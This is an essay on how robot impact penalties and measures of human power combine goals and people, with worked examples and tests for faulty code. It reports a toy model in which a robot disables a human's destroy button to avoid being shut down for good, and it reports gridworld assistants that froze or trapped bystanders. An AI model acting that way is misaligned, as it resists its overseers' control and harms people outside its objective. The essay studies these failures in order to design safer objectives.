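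Refusing to let one person's gain cancel another's loss makes a robot less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that grant favours to a requester, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. When the experimenters penalized favours that harmed the team, the harm rate among what the paper calls trap favours fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the requesters' success fell by the same amount. Feedback from an automatic check that reported later errors seemed instead to help agents keep granting favours in safer ways. The kitchen robot should likewise look for a safer way to help, such as using a lower shelf, before anyone decides how many points of baking are worth a point of coffee.

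When there is no lower shelf, taking turns can help. If the robot suits Ana one week and Ben the next, with the figures reversed, each of them gains 1 point a week on average. A penalty calculated separately for each action is still 2 every week. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* by measuring each person's welfare over all the choices that a model is expected to face, relative to choosing at random. A person's gains on some choices can then offset their losses on others. The model maximises total welfare without letting anyone fall below a set floor, so other people's gains can outweigh a person's loss only down to that floor.

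They tried this on the preferences of 2,387 people over chatbot responses. Maximising the total alone left some people worse off than random choice would have. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. A few people whose floors were hard to meet accounted for the loss. Averaging over many choices also assumes that Ben will still live there when his turn comes.

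Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider limiting the ratio of personal loss to public benefit. A limit of 1 point lost for every 2 that others gain would rule out the kitchen plan, in which Ben loses 4 and Ana gains 6. It would still let the robot smash Ben's water vat to save Ana from drowning in it. The default counts that rescue only as damage to Ben, so a designer who uses the default needs a separate reward for emergencies, like that of Tong and colleagues.

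A ratio has no upper limit, so a large enough gain for Ana could justify taking almost everything from Ben. Heitzig and Potham rule this out with an axiom that some losses of power are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset.

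## A published measure with opposite rules for goals and for people

The axiom that some losses of power are too large to offset belongs to a measure that Heitzig and Potham published in August 2026, which covers several possible goals for each of several people. The measure uses one rule to combine a person's goals and another to combine people, and the two depart from a plain sum in opposite directions. The first assigns a person more power when her chances are uneven across her goals, and the second gives the group a better score when power is divided evenly among people. Most of the philosophical arguments instead favor a plain average within each person and a stricter rule between people.

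Heitzig and Potham had used nearly the same formulas in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), choosing each for the incentives it would give a robot. They derived the 2026 formulas from axioms, which are conditions they think such a measure should meet.

### From goals to one person's power

A goal here is a set of states that would satisfy the person who has it. Her *capability* for that goal, C, is 1 if the present state already satisfies it and 0 if events have ended without satisfying it. In any other state it is

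C(s) = γ · E[ C(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. C is therefore the chance that she would reach the goal if she pursued it, reduced a little for every step it takes. If γ is 0.95 and Ana has an 80% chance of getting her vase back in exactly two steps, and no chance after that, her capability is 0.8 × 0.95², or 0.72. The calculation uses a model of how Ana would really behave, mistakes included, and it averages over everything Ben might want in the meantime. Because C stays between 0 and 1, no goal can outweigh the others just because someone gave it larger rewards, as could happen with AUP.

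Individual power, I, combines one person's capabilities:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, with ζ > 1

The sum runs over her possible goals. If she can attain two goals with certainty and no others, the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit of power, which is one free choice between two things. If she can attain four goals with certainty, she has 2 bits, and with eight she has 3.

Setting the exponent ζ (zeta) above 1 gives more weight to goals a person can attain reliably. Suppose Ana has four possible goals. In one house she can choose freely between two of them and can't attain the rest. In another she can only choose which of two coins to toss, and each side of each coin leads to a different goal, so her capability for every goal is 0.5. With ζ at 1, both houses give a sum of 2. With ζ at 2, the first still gives 2, or 1 bit, but the second gives 4 × 0.25 = 1, or 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham think she has more power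 in the first house.

They turn this judgement into an axiom. If Ana is less able to attain one goal than another, moving some capability from the harder goal to the easier one must increase her power. With ζ at 2, changing her capabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2 raises the sum from 0.52 to 0.68. Under other axioms, it doesn't matter which goal is which, a rise in any capability counts as a gain, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Together with an independence condition, these axioms imply that the measure must be based on a sum with one term per goal.

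Another axiom requires the ranking of states to stay the same if everything takes equally longer, which shrinks all capabilities by the same factor. Only powers of C meet this requirement. Suppose each goal contributed C + C² instead. Capabilities of 0.8 and 0 would then score 1.44 and rank above 0.45 and 0.45, which score 1.31. If all of them are divided by four, the second pair ranks higher, 0.25 to 0.24. The logarithm comes from requiring power to add up across unrelated parts of life, so that 2 bits in the kitchen and 3 in the garden make 5.

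This establishes only that ζ exceeds 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 because they find it natural for full control and pure chance to lie equally far from zero. Suppose there are four outcomes, each a separate goal. A person with full control over them has 2 bits. If chance alone picks among them with equal odds, she has −2 bits when ζ is 2, and −1 when ζ is 1.5. This symmetry is not evidence of how many options a real person would give up for a more reliable one.

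The exponent ζ matters in practice because people make mistakes. In one of the 2026 paper's toy models, a robot decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. If she is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any given alternative, and ζ is 2, six options are best and give her 1.09 bits. Two options give her 0.63 bits, and twenty give her 0.65 because she then picks the right one only 28% of the time. If ζ were 1.5, the best number would be about thirteen.

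### From people to a group

Present aggregate power, P, combines the individual figures:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I), with ξ > 0

This sum runs over people. Someone with little power contributes a large term, which the minus sign turns into a low score. When ξ (xi) is 1 and Ana has 3 bits and Ben has 1, their terms are 1/8 and 1/2, and P is 0.68. If each has 2 bits instead, both terms are 1/4, and P is 1.

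Several axioms for people match those for goals. P doesn't depend on which person has which level of power, it rises whenever anyone's power rises, and adding a person with unlimited power doesn't change it. But the transfer axiom reverses the one for goals: moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise P. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle, and Heitzig and Potham describe their reliability axiom for goals as its dual. Replacing the transfer axiom with the limited trade-off axiom gives the same formula.

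The transfer axiom measures power in bits, so it can require P to rise even when the total number of options falls. For example, when Ana goes from 3 bits to 2, she loses four of her eight options, while Ben gains only two by going from 1 bit to 2.

The parameters connect the measure to the rules in earlier sections. As ξ approaches 0, P ranks states by the total number of bits, which is equivalent to ranking them by the Nash product of everyone's sums. As ξ grows very large, only the weakest person counts, as under maximin. Within a person, ζ near 1 gives a plain sum of capabilities, while a very large ζ leaves only her most attainable goal. Raising ζ therefore shifts weight towards the best case within a person, whereas raising ξ shifts it towards the worst-off people.

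The proofs show which formulas fit the axioms. The two transfer axioms already assume that the formulas for goals and for people should curve in opposite directions, so the proofs can't justify that choice. A designer who dropped the reliability axiom and kept the others could also set ζ below 1, which would favour spreading one person's capability evenly over her goals.

### Protecting the last binary choice

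In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose a ξ of 1 because it protects what they call a person's last binary choice. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 1 bit. Their terms are 1/2 each, and P is 0. If the robot removes Ana's choice, she has 0 bits and her term rises to 1. Giving Ben more options can't offset this loss, because his term always stays above zero, which keeps the total above 1 and P below 0.

Gains for Ben alone can't offset Ana's loss, but gains for Ben and Carla together can. With three people at 1 bit each, the total is 1.5. If Ana drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits, the total is 1 + 1/8 + 1/8, or 1.25, and P rises from −0.58 to −0.32. Heitzig and Potham (2026) state the general result that gains for k other people, who start with 1 bit each, can never offset the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To rule out such an offset, ξ must be at least 6.6 with 99 other people and about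 20 with a million, so a designer can't choose ξ without knowing roughly how many people the robot will affect.

The other people's starting options also matter. If Ben starts with no choice, the robot can raise P by taking away Ana's two options and giving Ben three.

Above the last bit, the rule allows more trade-offs between people. With ξ at 1, and if both people have plenty of options, the robot can justify taking one option from Ana by giving Ben two more. If Ben already has twice as many as she does, it must give him five. The authors concede that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that some things are up to each person whatever others stand to gain.

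### The score of a pooled list

Suppose a designer applies the formula for individual power to a pooled list of goals without recording which person each goal belongs to. Ana and Ben each have two possible goals, ζ is 2, and ξ is 1. The capabilities add up to 2 in every row.

| Ana's capabilities | Ben's capabilities | Pooled score (bits) | P (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
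| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.71 | −1.29 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.71 | −5.66 |

In the second row, each housemate has one goal within easy reach and one nearly out of reach. Under the formula, this is an improvement for both of them, so P rises. In the third row, both of Ana's goals are within easy reach and both of Ben's are nearly out of reach. Ben's squared capabilities add up to 0.02, so his term is 50, while Ana's is 0.6, and P falls sharply. The pooled score is the same in both rows because it combines the same four numbers.

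A robot that maximises the pooled score would therefore have a reason to take capability from Ben and give it to Ana. This is worse than a pooled average, which gives all three rows the same score. The pooled version of this formula gives a higher score when capability is concentrated in one person, because it applies to two people an exponent that makes sense only for one person's options.

The table leaves out an assumption that affects the size of the collapse. The 2026 axioms include *coverage*, which requires every state to satisfy at least one goal on each person's list. Everyone then always has a capability of 1 for some goal, so nobody's power can fall below 0 bits and nobody's term can exceed 1. With one such goal added to each list, the pooled scores become 1.58, 1.86 and 1.86, while P becomes −0.42, −0.14 and −0.45. The pooled score still rewards taking from Ben, and P still falls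 from the first row to the third, but by 0.03 bits instead of 3.66.

At low levels of capability, coverage can even make P favour concentrating capability in one person. If Ana and Ben have each attained one goal and have a capability of 0.3 for each of their two unmet goals, P is −0.76. If the robot then raises Ana's two capabilities to 0.6 and cuts Ben's to 0, P rises to −0.66. This happens because capabilities are squared, so doubling a small one quadruples its contribution, while Ben can't fall below 0 bits. P still favours concentration in this example when ξ is 3, but not when it is 4. Heitzig and Potham describe the same effect for resources, which their robot would split equally unless power rises very steeply with the amount someone receives.

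Dropping coverage creates the opposite problem. If Ben can attain none of his goals, his term is infinite and so is the group's disempowerment, whatever happens to anyone else. The robot would then have no reason to protect Ana. A designer using the across-person formula has to decide how bad it is for someone to be unable to attain any of their goals, and choosing ζ and ξ doesn't settle this.

### Options and guesses

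The goals on these lists are things a person could choose to pursue, not guesses about what she wants. This distinction determines whether the within-person rule is useful in an impact penalty.

The two houses show why. Ana's capabilities for the four goals are 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the first house and 0.5 each in the second. If she can choose among the goals, the first house is better because she can pick one she is certain to achieve. If she instead has exactly one of the goals and the robot doesn't know which, her overall chance of achieving it is one half in both houses. But in the first house, her goal is equally likely to be certain or impossible. A designer who is cautious about guessing wrong would prefer the second house, because it leaves her some chance whatever she wants. That designer should use a ζ below 1, which the reliability axiom forbids.

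A defender could reply that a half chance is often worth less than half as much as a certainty, because Ana can't plan around it. This is a fair reason to discount unreliable capabilities even for a goal the robot is only guessing at, but it doesn't show that the robot should gamble on which goal she has.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course. The robot could start out ignorant, learn about people's goals as it goes along, and replace the sum over goals with an expected value under its current beliefs:

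I = log₂ Σ p · C^ζ

where p is the probability that a goal is the real one. By adjusting how fast the robot learns and forgets, a designer could move it between pure empowerment and ordinary assistance.

The change can reverse the robot's decision. Plan G scratches Ana's vase, and Plan H crates it up in the attic. Suppose that each goal has a capability of 1 if the robot does nothing, and that a loss of 10 points reduces it to 0. Plan G then leaves capabilities of 0.9 for flowers and 0 for a sale, and Plan H leaves 0.7 and 0.6. With ζ at 2, the plain sum is 0.81 for Plan G and 0.85 for Plan H, so the robot chooses Plan H. With probabilities of 0.95 for flowers and 0.05 for a sale, the expected values are 0.77 and 0.48, so it chooses Plan G.

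Using the expected value also breaks the link with the last binary choice. Probabilities add up to 1, so the value of I can never exceed 0 bits, and someone who can attain every goal on her list has 0 bits however long the list is. A guarantee about going from 1 bit to 0 therefore no longer applies to anyone. Multiplying by the number of goals would restore the old scale, but the score would then depend on how finely the designer lists them. Heitzig and Potham mention the substitution briefly in their conclusion and don't work out which axioms survive it, but at least one, neutrality between goals, does not.

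Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show that the two readings are mathematically close. If all N goals are equally likely and C^ζ stands for the chance of success with a given goal, individual power equals log₂ N plus the logarithm of the overall chance of success. The same sum can therefore be read as an average over guesses. But they add that the robot "holds no belief over which member is live", and they assign the probabilities to an observer who watches what Ana does and tries to infer her goal.

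### A quantity to increase

An impact penalty gives a robot reasons to leave things alone. The robot tries to raise P, so P also gives it reasons to step in. The full objective adds up P over future moments, with discounting and extra weight on bad ones, then combines the possible futures in a risk-averse way. The robot picks higher-scoring actions more often but doesn't always pick the best one, as a precaution against errors in the measure. In one toy model, a person has one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it. For most parameter settings, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can never help her again.

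P is an odd objective when the number of people can change, because each additional person with less than unlimited power adds a term to the sum and so lowers the score. If Ana is at home with 1 bit, P is 1. If Ben, who has 3 bits, then visits, P drops to 0.68, although nobody has lost anything. A robot whose model covers only the people in the house could keep P higher by locking Ben out. This problem in population ethics arises with only two people, although Heitzig and Potham expect such difficulties "in very large contexts".

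The paper also sketches a version that is closer to a penalty. The robot would work for whoever is in charge of it, under a constraint that the group's power must not decline in the long run. An action is permissible only if the expected stream of future disempowerment is no worse than if P stayed at today's level forever. Suppose P is 0 today, each moment counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the weight on bad moments is at its simplest setting. The robot may then let P drop to −1 for one step if P stays at 0.17 or above from then on.

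This constraint uses the present as its baseline, so the robot must also prevent or make up for losses of power that it didn't cause. If it can't, the constraint permits no action. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that constraints of this kind may be impossible to satisfy.

The measure is goals-first because it combines goals, then people, then time, then chance. An appendix considers combining each person's power over her lifetime before comparing people. The two orders can give different results when people take turns having power. Suppose Ana has 2 bits and Ben 0 this week, and the figures are reversed next week. P at each moment doesn't depend on which person has which amount, so the original order scores this the same as giving Ana 2 bits and Ben 0 in both weeks, apart from discounting. With the lifetime order and a ξ of 2, taking turns scores −1.64 and favouring Ana in both weeks scores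 −2.09. If ξ is 1 and the other weights are at their simplest setting, the two orders give the same formula, so the two cases again score the same.

Heitzig and Potham keep the original order for what they call pragmatic reasons. It gives a figure for the present moment that can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, and economists who study growth and climate policy usually combine people before time. This order may be adequate for comparing generations, but in a shared kitchen, a rule that doesn't distinguish turn-taking from favouritism misses a difference the housemates would care about. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham raise the possibility of measuring the power of groups as well as individuals, since some goals take several people to reach.

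### Evidence and follow-ups

The 2026 paper analyses toy models and contains no experiments. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small gridworld with one human, who was behind a locked door that only the robot could open. The robot had no information about where she wanted to go. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. The result supports the idea of raising someone's power without guessing her goal. It can't support the across-person rule, because with one person P is ξ times I, and changing ξ never changes which state has more power.

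The closest experiment with two people used a different measure, empowerment. Yang and colleagues retrained their assistant to increase the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new one increased it in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. They point out that there is no obvious way to choose the weights. A rule like P would replace fixed weights with ones that depend on who currently has least, but nobody in these papers has trained an agent that way with several people present.

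Heitzig co-authored two follow-ups that appeared in November 2026. In one, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare individual power with empowerment, the information measure that Yang and colleagues used. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. The robot can either give her a board of seven switches that do nothing she cares about or help her attain her goals. Her empowerment is 9 bits with the switches and 3.7 bits with the help, although she can reach all four goals with the help and none with the switches. This shows that the worry about the housemate with forty useless lamps is justified, because a measure that leaves out goals can score useless options above useful help.

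Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that individual power is a safe objective either. A robot that maximises it can exploit the choice of goals on the list, a failure they examine in a companion manuscript. They also drop coverage and assume that no goal has been attained at the start. They consider only one human, so the hopeless-position problem between people doesn't arise.

To compute anyone's capability, a robot needs a model of who is present, what they can do and what would happen next, and the measure assumes it has one. In the other follow-up, *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to write such models from descriptions in words. For nine simple games with known rules, 134 of 135 attempts ran correctly, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. The most common fault was added structure.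 Some mismatches are harmless, because two people can reasonably divide the same situation into different states. An error about who is present is more serious for P, because if the model leaves Ben out, he has no term in the sum and no value of ξ can protect him.

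## Detecting a penalty that has mixed up the two levels

A designer can choose sensible rules for combining goals and for combining people and still write code that applies them to the wrong entries. The penalty will look normal because a pooled list also produces a plausible number for every plan. To find the fault, a reviewer has to change the list in a controlled way and check whether the robot's choice changes when it should.

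### Counting goals as votes

The simplest fault occurs when bystanders' lists of possible goals differ in length. Suppose the designer lists one possible goal for Ana and four for Ben, and the software weights all five equally. Under Plan E, Ana loses 10 points and Ben loses none. Under Plan F, Ana loses none and Ben loses 3, whichever goal he has.

| How the software combines the losses | Plan E | Plan F | Choice |
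|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the pooled list | 10/5 = 2 | 12/5 = 2.4 | E |
| Average within each person, then across people | (10 + 0)/2 = 5 | (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 | F |
| Average of the pooled list, with Ana's goal split into four copies | 40/8 = 5 | 12/8 = 1.5 | F |

In the pooled list, Ben has four entries and Ana has one, so his loss of 3 counts for more than her loss of 10. Splitting Ana's goal into four copies reverses the choice, although nothing about her has changed. Two copies are enough, because Plan E would then score 20/6 and Plan F 12/6.

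This bias tends to favour the people the robot knows best. After months of watching Ben, the robot may list dozens of things he might want, but only one or two for a guest who arrived this morning. If people can edit their own lists, Ben can also gain influence by replacing "use my desk" with "write at my desk", "eat at my desk" and "read at my desk". Heitzig and Potham warn in an appendix that specifying the set of goals by hand invites distortion and manipulation, because some goals have many more variations than others and some are much broader.

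In their own measure, extra variants have the opposite effect. If both housemates can attain everything on their lists with certainty, Ana's single goal gives her 0 bits of power and Ben's four goals give him 2 bits, even if his four goals hardly differ. The across-person rule gives more weight to people with less power, so Ben's long list reduces his protection. With ξ at 1, halving the sum of Ben's capabilities raises the group's disempowerment total by a quarter as much as halving Ana's. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the person with the longest list gets the most protection.

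Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding hand-written lists by treating every possible state of the world as a goal. Everyone then has a list of the same length, but the weights still depend on how finely the model divides the world. If the model records which of four shelves holds Ben's mug, but only whether Ana's vase is whole, it contains more variants of what Ben cares about than of what Ana cares about.

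### Losses that a pooled list exaggerates or hides

A pooled worst case lets one person's improbable goal determine the choice for everyone. Suppose a robot can vacuum a home shared by five people either in the afternoon or at night. If it vacuums at night, each housemate loses 4 points from disturbed sleep, whatever else they want. If it vacuums in the afternoon, nobody loses anything unless Ben is recording music, which has a probability of 0.01. In that case, he loses 9 points.

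| Rule | Afternoon | Night | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case in the pooled list | 9 | 4 | Night |
| Average within each person, worst case across people | 0.09 | 4 | Afternoon |
| Worst case within each person, sum across people | 9 | 20 | Afternoon |

The robot vacuums at night and wakes the house only if the worst-case rule (maximin) applies both to each person's possible goals and between people. A pooled worst case applies it at both levels. The problem grows with the number of people. In a building with 200 residents and five possible goals each, any one of the thousand entries can determine the result regardless of the rest.

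The reviewer can detect this fault by lowering the probability of the recording in steps. If the code averages Ben's losses over his goals, the robot should switch to the afternoon once the probability drops below about 0.44. If the code uses a pooled worst case, the robot keeps vacuuming at night at probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and one in a million, and switches only at zero. The worst-case version of the considerate reward, from Alamdari and colleagues, behaves this way.

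A pooled average can hide someone who loses under every goal. For example, fifty residents might each have four equally likely goals. Under one plan, every resident loses 0.16 points on every goal. Under another, Ben loses 8 points on every goal and nobody else loses anything. The pooled average loss is 0.16 for both plans. That is fine for a designer who wants a plain average across people, because pooling makes no difference with these weights. But a designer who wants maximin between people should get scores of 0.16 and 8. Applying the within-person formula for power to a pooled list is even worse, since it can reward the robot for taking from Ben and giving to Ana.

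Uncertainty about Ben's goals can't excuse this plan, because he loses 8 points whichever goal is real. The reviewer can look for such cases by printing each person's smallest loss across their possible goals. Ben's smallest loss is 8. Under Plan G, which scratches Ana's vase, her smallest loss is 1 and her largest is 10. The reviewer can find the smallest loss without knowing any probabilities, but it will be 0 if the list includes even one far-fetched goal that the plan doesn't affect. The reviewer should therefore print each person's expected loss beside it.

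### Four tests on invented losses

The reviewer can do most of this work without a trained robot. If the code takes a table of losses, probabilities and names, she can give it small invented tables and compare the results. If a neural network estimates the whole penalty from camera images, she has to stage the situations instead, which makes it much harder to change only one thing at a time.

The reviewer can start by splitting a goal into variants, as in Plans E and F. The robot's choice should stay the same. She should add the variants before the software assigns weights, because a faulty pooled list will pass if she divides the original weight among them herself. The variants should also differ slightly, such as "put tulips in the vase" and "put roses in the vase", in case the software deletes exact duplicates.

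A changed choice could also come from a fault within one person's list. If Ana has two equally weighted goals, flowers and a sale, splitting the flower goal into three variants raises its share of her list from a half to three quarters, without taking weight from Ben. To tell the two faults apart, the reviewer can copy every goal on Ana's list the same number of times. Ana's average then stays the same, so if the robot's choice still changes, her extra entries must have taken weight from Ben.

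The relabelling test compares Plan A, with losses of 0 and 8, and Plan B, with losses of 5 and 5. In the first run, the two losses belong to two equally likely goals that Ana might have. In the second, one belongs to Ana and the other to Ben, and each has one certain goal. If the designer wants an average within each person and a worst case across people, the penalty should favour Plan A in the first run and Plan B in the second. If it favours the same plan in both, the code is applying one rule to the whole list, which is a fault unless the designer intended it. If it favours Plan B first and then Plan A, the code has the two rules swapped.

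The reviewer should compare the robot's choices in the two runs, not the plans' scores. Under a rule that averages within people and adds across them, Plan A's score rises from 4 in the first run to 8 in the second because two certain losses have replaced two half-likely ones. Plan B's score rises from 5 to 10 for the same reason, so the robot picks Plan A both times.

The reviewer can then change the correlation between people's goals while keeping each person's probabilities the same. Plan C, which takes away the kettle, is a good test because each housemate wants the kettle with probability one half. The reviewer compares a case in which exactly one of them wants it with a case in which they always agree. If the penalty takes the worst case across people, the score should stay at 4 in the goals-first order and fall from 8 in the first case to 4 in the second in the people-first order.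 A people-first penalty that gives 6 in both cases has been calculated as if the housemates' goals were independent. If the penalty adds up people's losses instead, the score should be the same in both cases, in either order.

The last test checks whether a gain offsets a loss. In the rearranged kitchen, baking gains 6 points and coffee loses 4. If both goals are Ana's and equally likely, a penalty on her net loss should be 0. If Ana bakes and Ben drinks coffee, the penalty should be positive. A penalty of 0 in both cases means Ana's gain cancels Ben's loss. If the penalty is positive even when both goals are Ana's, the code is discarding her gains goal by goal or counting them as impact. That may be deliberate, especially if the designer distrusts the probabilities assigned to her goals.

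The next table gives the results for six penalties. Each cell shows the result before and after the change. The pooled averages discard any net gain at the end.

| Penalty | Split a goal: choice | Relabel a goal: choice | Change the correlation: score of Plan C | Move the loss to Ben: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average, equal weights | E → F | A → A | 4 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
| Pooled average, equal total weight per person | F → F | A → A | 4 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
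| Pooled worst case | F → F | B → B | 8 → 8 | 4 → 4 |
| Average within people, worst case across, goals-first | F → F | A → B | 4 → 4 | 0 → 4 |
| Average within people, worst case across, people-first | F → F | A → B | 8 → 4 | 2 → 4 |
| Worst case within people, average across | F → F | B → A | 8 → 8 | 4 → 2 |

No two rows are the same, so the four tests together can distinguish these penalties, but any one test alone can mislead. For example, a pooled worst case passes the splitting test because copying an entry never changes the largest loss. A pooled average with the right weights also passes, and relabelling exposes no fault in it if the designer wanted plain averages at both levels. In that case, only the kitchen example shows that one person's gains can hide another's losses.

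### A person missing from the list

All four tests rearrange entries already on the list, so a penalty can pass them even if it leaves out someone who lives in the house. Yang and colleagues studied what can happen to such a person, using assistants that had no impact penalty and whose objectives covered only one user.

They define disempowerment as a fall in the bystander's empowerment, added up over an episode with later moments counting for less:

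disempowerment = (bystander's total with a reference assistant) − (bystander's total with the trained assistant)

A positive result means the trained assistant has reduced the bystander's influence. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random and the measure used a three-step horizon.

Their theorem concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, relative to the reference assistant. The bystander's total empowerment falls if the trained assistant takes such actions so much more often that her extra losses exceed all her gains from other differences. Suppose the discounted number of extra actions over an episode is 4, each lowers her empowerment by at least 0.5, and she gains at most 1 from other differences. Her net loss is then at least 1. The theorem is little more than arithmetic, but it does show that the loss comes from the assistant's choices,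 since a corridor that the assistant could block does the bystander no harm if the assistant never blocks it.

To test this, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small gridworlds with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching a goal square, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. Both follow a standard route-planning algorithm and don't learn to work around the assistant. The layout generator places boxes next to the user at the start, which gives the assistant something to do.

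One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment. The other inferred the user's goal and tried to help the user reach it. The experimenters tested both in 100 random five-by-five layouts for each of four levels of ability, and counted the layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
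| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Disempowerment didn't always increase with the assistant's ability. Letting the empowerment-maximising assistant move any box from anywhere significantly reduced the disempowerment rate, from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it got in the bystander's way less often because it had more ways to help the user. The differences between the two objectives were significant only for the two most capable assistants.

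The largest difference appeared when the assistant could freeze the bystander. An assistant that pursues the user's goal may treat her movements as interference, which freezing her removes. The empowerment calculation already assumes that she moves at random, so it gives the assistant less reason to stop her. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the recorded behaviour, in which the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when she tried to move near the user.

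Less capable assistants also blocked the bystander. One could push boxes but not pull them. It pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there.

The trapped bystander shows how much the figures depend on the baseline. A random assistant will sometimes free her by accident, so leaving her there counts as disempowerment. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, the trained one has taken nothing from her, so most impact penalties would record no loss. The definition also counts any fall as disempowerment, however small. An assistant whose effects on the bystander were equally likely to be slightly good or slightly bad would score about 50%, so the rates between 43% and 61% are weaker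 evidence of harm than they look, though the 96% rate is much harder to explain this way.

The first version of *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) warned about objectives that don't refer to anyone's goals. The later results suggest that the problem extends beyond those objectives. The assistant that pursued the user's inferred goal had the higher rate at every level of ability, so knowing what the user wants doesn't protect a bystander whom the objective ignores.

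To find anyone the penalty leaves out, the reviewer needs a source other than the penalty's list, such as a tenancy agreement, a staff rota or a day spent watching who comes through the door. She should then check that each person's entries affect the result. If she raises Ben's losses under one plan from 0 to 10 on every goal and the penalty stays the same, he is left out in practice, even if his name is on the list. With a worst-case rule, she should first set everyone else's losses to 0, because someone else's larger loss could hide the change.

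She can also measure everyone's empowerment in simulation, with and without the robot, to find people whose influence falls even though the penalty records no loss. This requires a model of what each person can do, but not a list of goals. Yang and colleagues mention the same difficulty with their joint objective, which raised the bystander's reward at the user's expense.

### Preference models that merge their annotators

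The reviewer can't run the relabelling test if nobody recorded which annotator gave which answer, as is common in the data used to train reward models. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects these answers but is missing from the model's input. This includes the annotator's identity, the instructions she followed and her carelessness, so it covers both differences between people and noise within one person.

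They proved that standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot asks students whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 point from seeing it, while the other 20% gain 10. Showing it produces an average gain of 1.2 points, but the chatbot learns to leave it out because 80% of the answers are against it. As with Plans E and F, the method counts entries instead of measuring losses.

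Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed models that predict a spread of scores for each response instead of a single number. They trained the models on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The spread showed that the input lacked information that affected the scores. It also let the experimenters score responses cautiously, using the bottom 1% of each response's predicted range. With this scoring, one model preferred the harmful answer to 13% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 25% for a standard model.

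That caution worked well when the spread came from two objectives, one of which was avoiding harm. If the spread came from different people, the same rule would let a small minority decide, much as a pooled worst case does. The model can't distinguish these two sources of spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) likewise uses the split among several annotators as a signal of "preference uncertainty", although the annotators may all be certain and disagree with each other.

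Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out what anonymous answers can reveal. An even split could mean that everyone answers at random, that two camps have firm and opposite views, or that nobody has a preference and the form forced them to choose. All three produce the same data, so no amount of it can separate them. Asking the same annotator twice can help:

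lasting disagreement = 2 × (how often two annotators disagree − how often one annotator contradicts herself)

If 70% of answers favour the first response, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 42% of the time. If a single annotator contradicts herself only 12% of the time, lasting disagreement is 0.6 on a scale where two equal camps that never change their answers score 1. If she contradicts herself 42% of the time, as often as two annotators disagree, lasting disagreement is 0 and the designer has no evidence of different camps. The form also has to let people abstain, so that the designer can separate random answers from forced ones.

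The formula assumes that the annotator's second answer doesn't depend on her first. If she remembers her first answer, she will tend to repeat it, which can make a random choice look like a firm view, so the reviewer should leave some time between the two questions. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, where 64 or fewer repeated pairs per question, with abstention allowed, reliably separated clearly different cases.

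Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous comparisons can't even reveal which response has the highest average value across types of people. They also found that Borda rankings depend on which alternatives the annotators see. In their calculations, changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could alter the ranking for 306 of 1,519 survey questions. A reviewer can use this as a version of the splitting test, because showing an alternative more often doesn't change anyone's preferences.

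Linking just two answers from the same person lets a developer estimate how much people differ, though the resulting correction to the average is only approximate. For datasets that are anonymous or contain too few answers from each person, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead uses the time people take to answer as a sign of how strongly they feel. Under its assumptions, this recovers the average preference. The average is enough for a designer who adds up everyone's preferences, but it can't show who loses most.

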